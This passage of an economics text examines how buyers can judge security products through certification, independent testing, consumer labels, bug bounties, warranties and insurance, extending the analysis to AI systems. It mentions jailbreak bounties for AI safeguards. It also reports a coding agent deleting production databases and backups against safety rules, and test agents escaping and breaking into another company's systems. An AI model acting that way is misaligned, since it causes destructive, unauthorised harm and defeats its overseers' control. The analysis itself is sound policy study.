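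Having the people who rely on a certificate hire the laboratory works less well when they are numerous and weak. Bank customers and online shoppers cannot organise to do it. Even when a large firm could pay for a thorough test, other buyers could use the results for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Murdoch and colleagues therefore suggest that, for payment systems, manufacturers should no longer be free to choose the laboratory and the type and level of certification. They also suggest publishing the reports so that a customer's expert can look for gaps in them.

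An authority could instead assign laboratories at random and pay them from a common fund, so that leniency no longer brings them business. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions.

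Random assignment alone would not make a laboratory work hard, since nobody sees its effort. The experiment changed several things at once, and the repeated measurements were probably important. Measurements are easier to repeat on a chimney than on a firewall, where a second tester may miss the same flaw as the first, or find one that the first could not reasonably have found.

Re-inspection also needs to be backed by a penalty. Suppose a laboratory gains $20,000 by passing a product it should have failed, because the vendor then returns with its next one. If inspectors re-test one certified product in twenty and recognise half of the wrong passes, the laboratory has a 2.5% chance of being caught, so only a penalty above $800,000 makes leniency unprofitable. Losing its licence might cost the laboratory that much, but the threat works only if laboratories believe it could happen. Auditors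 chosen and paid by AI developers have the same conflict of interest, and similar remedies are available.

Edelman proposes that certifiers should be liable for their worst mistakes if they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe earned a fee from a bad site only if it approved the site. He doubts that certifiers would accept liability voluntarily, because they would have to check more carefully and would still pay for some errors, and he notes that similar lawsuits against auditors and rating agencies in finance had mixed results. As a milder step, he suggests that regulators make certifiers publish the complaints they receive, as the US government does for airlines.

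How much liability the law imposes, and on whom, can decide whether anyone takes part. European law once gave special legal force to electronic signatures made with certified devices. In practice, anyone who bought such a device took on unlimited liability for any transaction that appeared to carry its signature, even one they had not signed. Anderson and Fuloria report that hardly anybody bought one. A certifier with unlimited liability for every breach at every customer would probably leave the business, so a workable rule would have to limit its liability to tests it claimed to have done but skipped or did carelessly.

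## Product tests, consumer labels and rewards for finding flaws

A vendor with a good product would hardly need a certifier if it could prove its quality to buyers directly. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that nearly all vendors who could do so would reveal their quality without being legally required to. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

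### Why silence should mark the worst product

Suppose five vendors sell products worth $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 a year to a customer. Buyers know these values but not which vendor's product has which value, and proof costs nothing. If every vendor stays silent, buyers pay the average of $40. The vendor of the $60 product therefore proves its quality and charges $60. The other four now average $35, so the vendor of the $50 product does the same. This continues until only the $20 vendor is silent, and buyers can infer what its product is worth. Economists call this process unravelling. It solves the lemons problem because the best sellers identify themselves instead of leaving the market.

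Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind this result. Security breaks most of them.

Proof of security is expensive. Suppose it costs $12 per customer in the example. The $60 vendor still gains from proving its quality, since it keeps $48 instead of $40. So does the $50 vendor, which keeps $38 instead of $35. But the $40 vendor would keep only $28, and it can get $30 by staying silent along with the two worst vendors. Unravelling stops there, and buyers cannot tell a $40 product from a $20 one.

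Many buyers also cannot interpret the result. Suppose only half of them understand the proof, the others pay $40 for any product, and vendors negotiate a price with each customer. Proof now earns the $60 vendor an extra $20 from half its customers, an average of $10 per customer, which is less than the $12 it costs. Even the best vendor offers no proof, so disclosure never starts.

Security also has no common measure. If each of the five vendors can find a test on which its own product comes first, all five will publish a result and buyers will learn very little. Dranove and Jin add that sellers who have to disclose one of several dimensions of quality may invest in that one and cut back on the others.

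The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products. If some vendors have never tested their products, a vendor with bad results can stay silent and pass for one that never ran a test.

Finally, the best sellers sometimes do not disclose their quality. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites a study by Luca and Smith in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and one by Bederson and colleagues in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. These sellers may expect customers to know already how good they are. Hotz and Xiao (2006) suggest that a firm, good or bad, may also prefer not to disclose even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers may compare products more closely and force prices down.

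### Antivirus laboratories and the NSS Labs dispute

Independent laboratories can lower the cost of proving product quality by testing many products at once. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) describes one such test, begun in May 2026. The laboratory ran 50 multi-stage attacks against 14 business security products. Each attack started with a deceptive email or similar means of entry and went on to data theft. Eleven products scored at least 92% and earned the laboratory's highest award.

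AV-Comparatives does not name the three that failed. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and SentinelOne, all large vendors of such products, are missing from the list of eleven, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether they failed or never took part. Withholding the names presumably makes vendors more willing to enter, but it also removes much of the penalty for failing.

A test of 50 attacks is also fairly imprecise. AV-Comparatives uses a combined score, but suppose for simplicity that a product passes if it stops at least 46 of the 50. If the attacks were independent, a product that stops 88% of such attacks in the long run would pass about 27% of the time, and one that stops 95% would fail about 10% of the time. The result is still far more informative than a customer's own experience, as long as future attackers behave roughly like the simulated ones.

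Vendors can also contest a test in court. CrowdStrike hired the American company NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, but ended the arrangement because it doubted the quality of the tests, which had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs bought Falcon through a reseller and tested it anyway. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication and lost, as The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reports. NSS Labs then published its review, which graded Falcon poorly.

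Two years later the companies settled on confidential terms. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS Labs withdrew the results, apologised, and said that it had not finished the test or switched on the product's prevention features. If so, the grade was worthless. But a company paying lawyers has reasons to retract even a sound test, and because the terms are secret, buyers have only the statement to judge by.

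NSS Labs had meanwhile brought an antitrust suit of its own against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. It objected to a standard that AMTSO's members had adopted, which requires testers to notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before they start, so that vendors can comment. TechTarget reports that NSS Labs likened this to handing out the answers before an exam. The Falcon test shows one reason vendors want notice, since CrowdStrike could have pointed out that the prevention features were off. But notice also gives vendors a chance to specially prepare their products for the test.

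The suit also concerned licences. CrowdStrike was one of many vendors whose terms forbade customers to test the product without permission, according to TechTarget. A vendor with such a clause can allow the tests it expects to do well on and block the rest, so buyers should discount favourable results published with its consent. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a similar term that barred customers from publishing reviews without its consent. NSS Labs dropped its suit in December 2019, before any trial, but kept the right to bring it again (NSS Labs 2019).

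### Vendors leave MITRE's evaluations

MITRE's test of 21 vendors was one round of the best-known comparison of endpoint detection software. Months before each round, MITRE announces which hacking group it will imitate. It then repeats that group's known methods step by step and records which steps each product detected. The figures below come from Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025).

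| Year | Participants | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | Two thirds of participants below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average almost 100% |

Each round imitates different attackers, so a change in the average does not measure progress. Much of the jump in 2025 probably came from the departure of the weaker participants, which would have raised the average even if no product had improved.

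Weak vendors fell silent, as the theory predicts, but Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks also left MITRE's evaluations in 2025, after doing well in them. Palo Alto Networks pointed out as it withdrew that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds. SentinelOne (2025) said that it wanted its engineers to work on its products instead. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that the test takes a lot of staff time and that his team may have made it too hard that year.

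Another possible reason is that a vendor with a perfect record cannot improve on it and could lose it. Dranove and Jin mention a theory that a seller with a high score may not disclose it for fear of having to disclose a lower one later. Nobody outside these companies knows whether this influenced them, but a buyer who took absence from the 2025 round as a sign of a bad product would probably have been wrong about all three.

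Participation was a weak sign of quality too, because vendors could prepare for the test and use the results in advertising. MITRE publishes counts for each attack step and gives no scores. Others, usually the vendors, calculate the percentages, according to *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed to have the only perfect result, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft each reported 100% under a looser definition of detection. After the 2025 round CrowdStrike advertised "100% detection, 100% protection, and no false positives". A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that vendors who claim 100% are probably choosing which results to report, using settings no customer would want, or treating the exercise as a contest.

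In the 2024 round, MITRE mixed harmless activity with the attacks to make the test more like a real network. Techzine reports that some vendors responded with unrealistic settings that raised an alert for all kinds of harmless activity, which would have overwhelmed a customer's security staff with false alarms. These vendors improved the detection results that buyers would see by accepting more false alarms, which buyers would notice only after the purchase. MITRE also lets vendors adjust a product during the test and merely marks the change. A detection after such an adjustment shows that the vendor can make its product recognise an attack it already knows about.

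MITRE has tried to fix this. It says it rebalanced the 2025 round to reward alerts that security staff can act on, and its *RSAC 2026* (2026) promises a single scoring framework for 2026, with no vendor-controlled results.

Some of its former participants have gone elsewhere. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined PIVOT, a test run by the British company SE Labs. SE Labs' staff imitate real hacking groups and follow each attack to the end, to separate products that stop an intruder from those that only notice one. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027. Palo Alto Networks also passed AV-Comparatives' test in 2026, so it was not avoiding all tests. Still, vendors that can move between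 tests have the opportunity to choose a lenient one, and a demanding tester risks losing participants.

### Labels for connected devices

A household that buys a webcam will not read a report on attack simulations, so several governments have tried labels. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency started its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which has four levels, in 2020. At the first level, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password and receiving software updates. At the second, the maker also declares that it considered security during design. At the third, an approved laboratory examines the software, and at the fourth it also tries to break into the device.

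These levels cover features and effort, which a maker or a laboratory can check, and are weak evidence of how many break-ins a household will avoid. The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore must reach at least the lowest level. A label is valid only while the maker updates the device, up to a maximum of three years, which partly addresses the complaint that a certificate describes an old version.

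The American equivalent has not reached shops. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead the private bodies that would award it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the agency paused the programme in June 2025 over the company's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. One of the eleven bodies conditionally approved to award the label withdrew that August, and UL Solutions stepped down in December. The FCC (2026) reopened applications in January 2026.

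In April 2026 the FCC gave the lead role to ioXt Alliance, a non-profit certification body. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (FCC, 2026) shows that staff were still reviewing the first recommended standards and had not yet asked for public comment. More than two years after the programme began, makers therefore had no final standard to meet. ioXt also has conditional approval to award the label, so it will help write the standards while competing for the business of makers who have to meet them.

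The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets compulsory minimum security requirements for products with digital elements. These products will need to meet them before they can carry the CE marking, which many kinds of products need for sale in the EU. As adopted, the act requires makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, starting in September 2026, and to meet most other requirements from December 2027. Makers of most products assess their own products, but firewalls and intrusion detection systems need an outside assessor, whom the maker chooses and pays.

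Every legal product will carry the CE marking, so the marking cannot help a shopper choose between two of them. Like some certificates, it works by keeping the worst products off the market. How high the minimum standard will be in practice depends on how truthfully makers assess their own products and how often authorities check.

### What buyers will pay for a label

A label rewards good makers only if buyers will pay for it. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, asked people in Britain to choose between hypothetical devices that differed in price, functions and label. Participants preferred devices with a label, unless the label implied weak security. They were willing to pay as much for two of the labels as for premium functions. In a voluntary scheme with several levels, a maker that can earn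 only the lowest grade may therefore do better without a label.

People can overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical, so *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2023) attached real consequences to the choices of 180 online participants. They still paid significantly more for better security and privacy practices. They put the most value on a maker storing data in a form that did not identify them, and the least on two-factor login, mainly because it was a nuisance. Buyers may therefore pay for the protection they find attractive, which is not necessarily the protection that prevents the most break-ins.

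In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) had people buy goods online. When search results showed a privacy rating for each shop, buyers paid about 60 cents more on a purchase of about $15 to use a shop with a better rating. This 4% premium was for privacy rather than security. The result points in the same direction as people's stated preferences, but the experiment put the rating next to the price, where buyers would see it. In a real shop, buyers also consider brand and appearance, and none of these studies used ordinary sales data. Labels probably raise what people will pay, but by less than surveys suggest.

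### Rewards for finding flaws

A vendor can also offer money to anyone who breaks its product. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Stuart Schechter (2002) proposed using such rewards to measure a system's security by its cost to break, the amount somebody would have to spend to find the next flaw. If a vendor publicly offers $100,000 for a new flaw and nobody claims it, finding one probably costs more than that.

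Suppose a researcher would need $40,000 worth of time for a 30% chance of finding a flaw. With a reward of $100,000, she would expect to earn $30,000, so she would not try. With a reward of $150,000, she would expect $45,000 and would start looking. Schechter suggested raising the reward until somebody claims it, which would give a much closer estimate of the cost of finding a flaw than a fixed reward.

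Unlike a year without a breach at a customer's site, an unclaimed reward can be good evidence that a product is strong, because the reward pays people to attack it. Suppose the reward has a 90% chance of going unclaimed for a year if the product is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. A buyer who initially thought the two equally likely should be 75% sure the product is strong after a year with the reward unclaimed. In the earlier example, ten years without a breach raised the buyer's confidence to only about 55%.

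This depends on people looking for flaws. If there is a 50% chance that any skilled researcher tries, the buyer's estimate rises only to about 59%. Vendors rarely publish how many people tried or for how long, so buyers usually have to guess.

A reward can also signal that a product is secure. With the same figures, the strong vendor expects to pay $10,000 a year and the weak one $70,000. If the offer brings in $50,000 of extra business, only the strong vendor gains from making it. But the vendor usually writes the rules, decides which flaws count and judges the claims. A weak vendor can therefore advertise a large reward under rules so narrow that it rarely has to pay.

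An unclaimed reward does not prove that nobody has found a flaw. An attacker who can make $500,000 from a flaw has no reason to report it for a $100,000 reward. A 30% chance of finding one is worth $150,000 to him and $30,000 to a researcher seeking the reward, so he would search where the researcher would not. An unclaimed reward therefore helps to show that a product is safe from people who would gain less than the reward by exploiting a flaw.

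Rainer Böhme (2005), in *Vulnerability Markets*, raised another problem with rewards that rise over time and fall back after each claim. Somebody who finds two flaws at once will sell one and keep the other until the reward recovers. Meanwhile, the rising reward would make the product look more secure to buyers, even though the finder knew a way in. Böhme thought tradable contracts would be more informative. An exchange would sell pairs of contracts, one paying a fixed sum if somebody demonstrates a flaw in a given program by a certain date and the other paying if nobody does. Their prices would reflect traders' estimates of the chance of a flaw and change as traders learned more. The market would still need a trusted party to decide whether a flaw was real.

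The number of rewards a vendor pays is also an ambiguous sign of product quality. A vendor that pays for many flaws may have a bad product, or may be repairing a decent one faster than its rivals. Judging vendors by this number would penalise those that attract the most searchers.

### Rewards offered by AI developers

AI developers offer the usual rewards for finding flaws in their software. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Developers also pay people to get past the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help, for example with biological weapons. A "universal jailbreak" is a single method that defeats such a safeguard across a whole set of forbidden questions.

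An unclaimed reward may prove little about a product's security, as Anthropic's experience shows. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguard, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. In February 2025 it opened a revised version to the public for a week-long challenge. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The two versions differed, since the prototype had refused too many harmless requests. Still, anyone who had concluded from the first result that the method was close to unbreakable would have been proved wrong within weeks. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a later safeguard.

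OpenAI offered $25,000 in July 2025 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and made the same offer for GPT-5 that September. An unclaimed reward would suggest that breaking the safeguard costs an ordinary researcher more than about $25,000, a sum that a government or a wealthy criminal group could easily afford.

Like certificates, these rewards are limited in scope. Google's programme for its AI products, which opened in October 2025 with rewards of up to $30,000, pays for security flaws such as those that expose a user's data, but not for jailbreaks. OpenAI selected the participants in its biological challenges from applicants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. These restrictions are understandable, since a published method could help somebody do harm, but outsiders learn how many people tried, and whether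 anyone succeeded, only if OpenAI tells them.

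## Warranties, liability and penalties for false claims

A warranty is a seller's advance promise to pay the customer if the product fails in a stated way, whereas a reward goes to a researcher who finds a way into the product. Because the seller pays when an attacker gets in, a warranty costs a weak vendor more than a strong one.

The strong and weak products from the earlier example show how a warranty could undo the lemons problem. The strong one costs $30 a year to supply and leaves a 2% chance of a breach that costs the customer $2,000. The weak one costs $10 and leaves a 4% chance. If a vendor also promises to pay W dollars after a breach, its yearly cost per customer is

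30 + 0.02W for the strong product, and 10 + 0.04W for the weak one.

The two products cost the same to supply when W is $1,000. The weak product is cheaper to supply below that amount, and the strong one is cheaper above it. If a strong vendor promises the full $2,000, its cost is $70 and it can charge $80. A weak vendor making the same offer would have costs of $90 and lose $10 on each customer. The buyer, who would expect to lose $100 a year without protection, gets complete cover for $80 and does not have to inspect anything.

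### A model of warranties and investment

*Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) models a vendor that chooses how much to invest in security as well as what to promise. Buyers see the price and the share of the loss that the warranty covers, but not the investment. The buyers are all alike and choose the offer with the lowest expected total cost.

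In one of their examples, a breach costs the buyer 500, the chance of a breach without protection is 50%, and the vendor has a fixed cost of 5. An investment of z reduces the chance of a breach to

0.5/(0.9z + 1).

The formula comes from Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, in which the first units of investment reduce the risk most and no finite sum eliminates it.

Without a warranty, a vendor that invests cannot charge more, because buyers cannot see the investment. Competition drives investment to 0 and the price to 5. The buyer pays 5 and expects to lose 250, for a total of 255.

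Now suppose that the warranty covers a share w of the loss. The vendor expects to pay out 250w/(0.9z + 1), and one more unit of investment saves it 225w/(0.9z + 1)². It keeps investing until that saving falls to 1, which happens when

0.9z + 1 = 15√w.

With full cover, the investment z is 14/0.9, or about 15.6, and the breach risk is 0.5/15, or 3.3%. In a competitive market the price covers the fixed cost (5), the investment (15.6) and the expected payouts (16.7), for a total of about 37.2. The buyer has no other cost.

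| Share of loss covered | Investment | Breach risk | Price | Buyer's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 5 | 255 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 33% | 7.2 | 172 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 10.5% | 14.4 | 62 |
| 50% | 10.7 | 4.7% | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| 100% | 15.6 | 3.3% | 37.2 | 37.2 |

The first unit of investment saves the vendor 225w, where w is the share of the loss the warranty covers, so the vendor invests nothing if w is below 1/225, or about 0.44%. Cover of 10% achieves almost nine tenths of the improvement from full cover, and going from half to full cover saves the buyer only another 2. The ranking does not depend much on the starting risk. With the 90% starting risk that Woods and Simpson use for their long-run charts, full cover reduces the buyer's total from 455 to about 49.

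Buyers can also infer the risk of a breach from a vendor's offer. A vendor will not normally charge less than it expects to pay out, so the price divided by the covered share is an upper limit on the loss the buyer should expect with the product in place. At half cover, the price of 27.5 implies an expected loss of at most 55 and a breach risk of at most 11%. A better method is to ask the price of a little more cover. If another ten percentage points add 2.36 to the price, the vendor must expect an average loss of 23.6, which implies a risk of 4.7%. A vendor that quoted too low a price for the extra cover, to make its product look good, would lose money on every buyer who accepted. Woods and Simpson regard this as perhaps the most powerful inference, because the buyer does not need to know the vendor's costs.

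The inference assumes that the vendor knows its own risk, which Grigg doubts, and charges nothing extra for bearing it. The figures in the example are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real product. Woods and Simpson admit that real vendors invest in security without offering warranties, so the prediction of zero investment is too strong.

The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assigns the whole investment to one customer, while a software vendor spreads it over many. With 100 customers, each unit of investment saves the vendor 100 times as much in payouts, and the threshold falls from 0.44% of each loss to 0.0044%. A promise to cover even a small share of losses could therefore have a considerable effect on a large vendor, as long as the vendor expects to pay.

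### What the contracts cover

In *Cyber Warranties*, Woods and Moore read the terms of 15 warranties that vendors offered on security products. Two thirds promised only to repair or replace defective hardware or software. Such a promise is of little use to a firm whose data has been stolen, and it costs the vendor about the same whether or not the product stops attacks.

Of the other five, four covered attack expenses such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and the fifth covered only ransom payments. None covered regulatory fines or claims by other people harmed by the breach. The limits ranged from $10,000 to $5 million, depending on the size of the buyer.

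The exclusions differed widely. A backup company excluded breaches through weak or stolen passwords. A firm that reviews source code paid only if the attacker used a known flaw, which its contract defined using a list of 122 flaws. A monitoring company paid only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups that stay inside a network for a long time. Woods and Moore think the code reviewer's terms are reasonable, since nobody can promise to find every unknown flaw. The monitoring company's terms seem less reasonable, because ordinary attacks are more common and presumably easier to detect.

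Later warranties have higher advertised limits but similar conditions. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) lists 21 vendors that announced warranties between 2014 and 2023, with limits of up to $10 million. Rubrik, a backup company, announced a $5 million warranty in 2021, but that limit applied only to customers that stored at least 5 petabytes with it. The limit was $250,000 for customers that stored a tenth of that or less. SentinelOne and Sophos each promised up to $1 million but no more than $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need at least 1,000 infected machines to collect the full amount.

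The vendor's incentives depend on the average payout it expects per breach, which may be far below the warranty's limit. In the earlier example, a promise of $2,000 made the strong product cheaper to supply than the weak one. If the terms exclude 19 breaches out of 20, the vendor pays an average of $100 per breach. The strong product then costs $32 to supply and the weak one $14, so the weak product's vendor can advertise the same warranty at a profit.

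Woods and Moore conclude that most of these warranties transfer too little risk to fix the market, but they see some value in them, mainly in their effect on advertising. A vendor that claims to stop an attack and agrees to pay if it fails has a reason not to exaggerate, and a buyer who finds an advertised attack among the exclusions learns something about the product. However, even buyers who read the small print cannot easily compare two warranties, because each vendor defines the buyer's duties and the excluded events in its own way.

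### Careless buyers, disputed causes and small sellers

Vendors have good reasons for some of these conditions. A customer with full cover has less reason to be careful, which is moral hazard on the buyer's side. Suppose a customer can reduce its annual breach risk from 4% to 3% by spending $5 a year to install updates promptly. If a breach would cost $2,000, the updates save $20 a year on average. But if the warranty covers more than three quarters of the loss, the customer's own saving falls below $5 and it stops paying for the updates.

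Partial cover deals with this by leaving the customer with part of every loss. In the table above, a warranty for half the loss still gives the vendor nearly as much reason to invest as full cover does. Vendors mostly prefer to impose duties on customers instead. Most of the contracts that Woods and Moore read used vague phrases such as "proper maintenance", but the ones with higher limits tended to be specific. One made the customer give up the right to change the product's settings. Woods and Wolff found more detailed security requirements in warranties than in a sample of cyber insurance policies from 2007 to 2017.

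Such duties also give the vendor grounds to refuse payment. Nearly every large organisation has a machine without the latest update or an employee who skipped the training, and after a breach an investigator can usually find one. If the contract makes the duty a condition of cover, the vendor need not show that the lapse let the attacker in.

Even a careful customer may have trouble proving which vendor's product let the intruder in. Some warranties ask for evidence that a victim may not have. ThreatAdvice, for example, asks for the malware strain or data logs that show its traits. Woods and Wolff note that most insurers do not ask for this much detail. The vendor often holds the best records because its software monitored the machines, and it also decides whether to pay.

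The vendor must also be able to pay. A flaw in a security product tends to expose many customers at once. Suppose a vendor with assets of $50 million has promised $1 million each to 500 customers, and a single flaw lets attackers into the systems of 200 of them. The vendor owes $200 million and can pay 25 cents on the dollar. Limited assets also make the warranty a weaker signal of quality, because a vendor that would go bankrupt anyway loses no more by promising $10 million than by promising $1 million.

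Some vendors buy insurance against this. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, backs the warranty of the security company Deep Instinct, so customers are much more likely to get the money. But the warranty separates good vendors from bad ones only if the insurer can tell them apart. If it charges every vendor the average of $60 to cover a $2,000 warranty, the strong product costs $90 to supply and the weak one $70, so the weak vendor has the advantage again. This would happen if insurers relied on marketing material, as Debate Security's interviewees said some do.

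### Few recorded payouts

If warranties transferred much risk, vendors would sometimes have to pay. Insurers in the United States report their claims to regulators, but warranty providers don't have to, and Woods and Wolff found no data on warranty payouts. When one of the two researchers asked a salesperson at a security conference about payouts, the salesperson proudly replied that the company had never paid on its warranty.

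Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* (September 2024) quotes a similar statement by CrowdStrike's chief executive, who announced in 2022 that the company had not paid a single claim in the four years since it introduced its warranty. Coalition sells cyber insurance, so it has an interest in readers distrusting warranties. It also employs Daniel Woods, a co-author of all three studies discussed here, so these sources are less independent than they look. But the statement came from CrowdStrike itself, and no vendor seems to have published payout figures since.

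A lack of warranty claims is weak evidence that a vendor's product works, though the vendor can present it as proof. Coalition reports that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, 1,000 large customers would make about 264 claims in four years. A vendor with that many customers and no payouts must have either stopped nearly every attack that leads to a claim or written a contract that excludes nearly all of them. Coalition says the second is true of CrowdStrike, because many insured losses come from tricking employees into sending money, which software that monitors computers is not meant to prevent. It adds that regulators have received complaints from customers who thought they had bought something else.

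Warranties also tend to disappear. By Coalition's count, four of the six that vendors announced before 2020 had gone by 2024. WhiteHat Security, which made the first well-known promise in 2014, stopped advertising a warranty after a larger company bought it, and Cymmetria shut down. With a 6.6% chance of a claim each year, about 71% of large customers would get through five years without needing their warranty, and many would then find that it no longer existed, though the vendor had already gained publicity from it.

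### Guarantees for AI systems

AI vendors sell warranties too, and insurers back some of them. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as providers of cover for AI risks such as models performing worse than promised, hallucinations and intellectual property infringement.

Performance guarantees are probably the most promising, because the customer can measure performance. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model reads 95% of invoices correctly, and the customer checks 1,000 of them. A model with 97% accuracy would almost always pass, while one with 93% accuracy would pass less than 1% of the time. This works because accuracy on invoices is an experience quality, but a guarantee against rare and serious failures would have the same problem as a warranty on a firewall.

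Developers also make promises of their own, including indemnities, which are promises to bear the cost of claims that other people bring against the customer. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) mention in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI vendors have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. In the best-known indemnities, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. Microsoft's promise applies only if the customer kept the product's filters on, a condition that resembles the duties in a security warranty. Buyers may be able to infer from these indemnities how worried a developer is about its training data, but not whether the model will help somebody build a weapon or break into another company's network.

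A newer arrangement combines insurance with certification. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the start-up AIUC has raised $40 million to offer an insurance-backed standard for the security and reliability of AI agents. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, thinks that "the premium becomes the audit". This arrangement has an advantage over the certificates that vendors buy, because a certifier that also insures a product pays when the product fails, whereas an ordinary laboratory earns a fee for passing a bad product and bears none of the resulting loss.

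The history of cyber insurance is less encouraging. Woods and Wolff report that insurers inspected their customers closely in the late 1990s. They cite one insurer's estimate from 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping customers avoid losses. As more insurers entered the market, firms bought from those with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest requirements. The business remained profitable until ransomware spread. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of premiums that a typical large insurer spent on claims rose from about 23% to 77%. So an insurer can be lax for a decade when losses are rare, even with its own money at stake, and the record of claims for AI agents is only beginning.

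### What AI policies leave out

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article by a company founder, describes a standard clause, published in January 2026, that removes injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often state that they cover AI, but they may cap this cover at a low figure, so a firm with $5 million of insurance might get $500,000 for a loss involving AI.

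Another gap in insurance concerns losses that involve no intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. It broke safety rules by using an access token with too many permissions, but the token was valid. Many cyber policies pay only after unauthorised access, so it is unclear whether they would cover such a loss. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* predicts disputes over this and expects insurers to ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system. According to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the insurer Cowbell will respond by offering small and medium-sized American businesses a policy from January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or expose data.

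A company attacked by somebody else's agent usually has no contract with the developer, so a warranty to the developer's customers would not help it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis of such cases, finds that the victim's own cyber policy may well pay, since it typically covers unauthorised access by anyone or anything. The developer's insurance is less certain to pay. Its cyber policy would have to cover "system failure", and its professional liability policy would generally require the victim to allege a wrongful act by the developer.

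### Losses larger than the guarantor

A guarantor can lose no more than it has. If a developer with assets of $500 billion promised full compensation for an accident that would cost $10 trillion, it could cover only 5% of the loss. In Woods and Simpson's example, a vendor that covers 5% of losses invests about 2.6, compared with 15.6 under full coverage, and leaves a breach risk of 15% instead of 3.3%. A larger promise would not change this result, and a developer that expects an accident to bankrupt it has no reason to invest more in preventing an even larger one.

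Insurance raises the limit on what a seller can pay in claims, but doesn't remove it. An insurer collects premiums from many customers and counts on only a few of them having losses in any one year. That doesn't work if thousands of them use the same model and it fails in the same way for all of them. An executive of the insurance broker Aon, cited in Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake. Some policies therefore exclude events that hit many customers at once. Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, but an industry insider quoted by Woods and Wolff put the four largest at close to 80% of the market for cyber risk, so much of it ends up with the same few companies.

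NotPetya, the largest cyberattack so far, was malicious software that spread around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Insurance covered about $3 billion, of which only $300 million fell under policies written for cyber risk. Hurricane Ian, by comparison, cost $113 billion. No insurer could cover an AI catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, and there might be nobody left to make a claim. For harms of that size, a warranty or an insurance policy is no evidence that the developer has been careful enough.

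### Liability imposed by law

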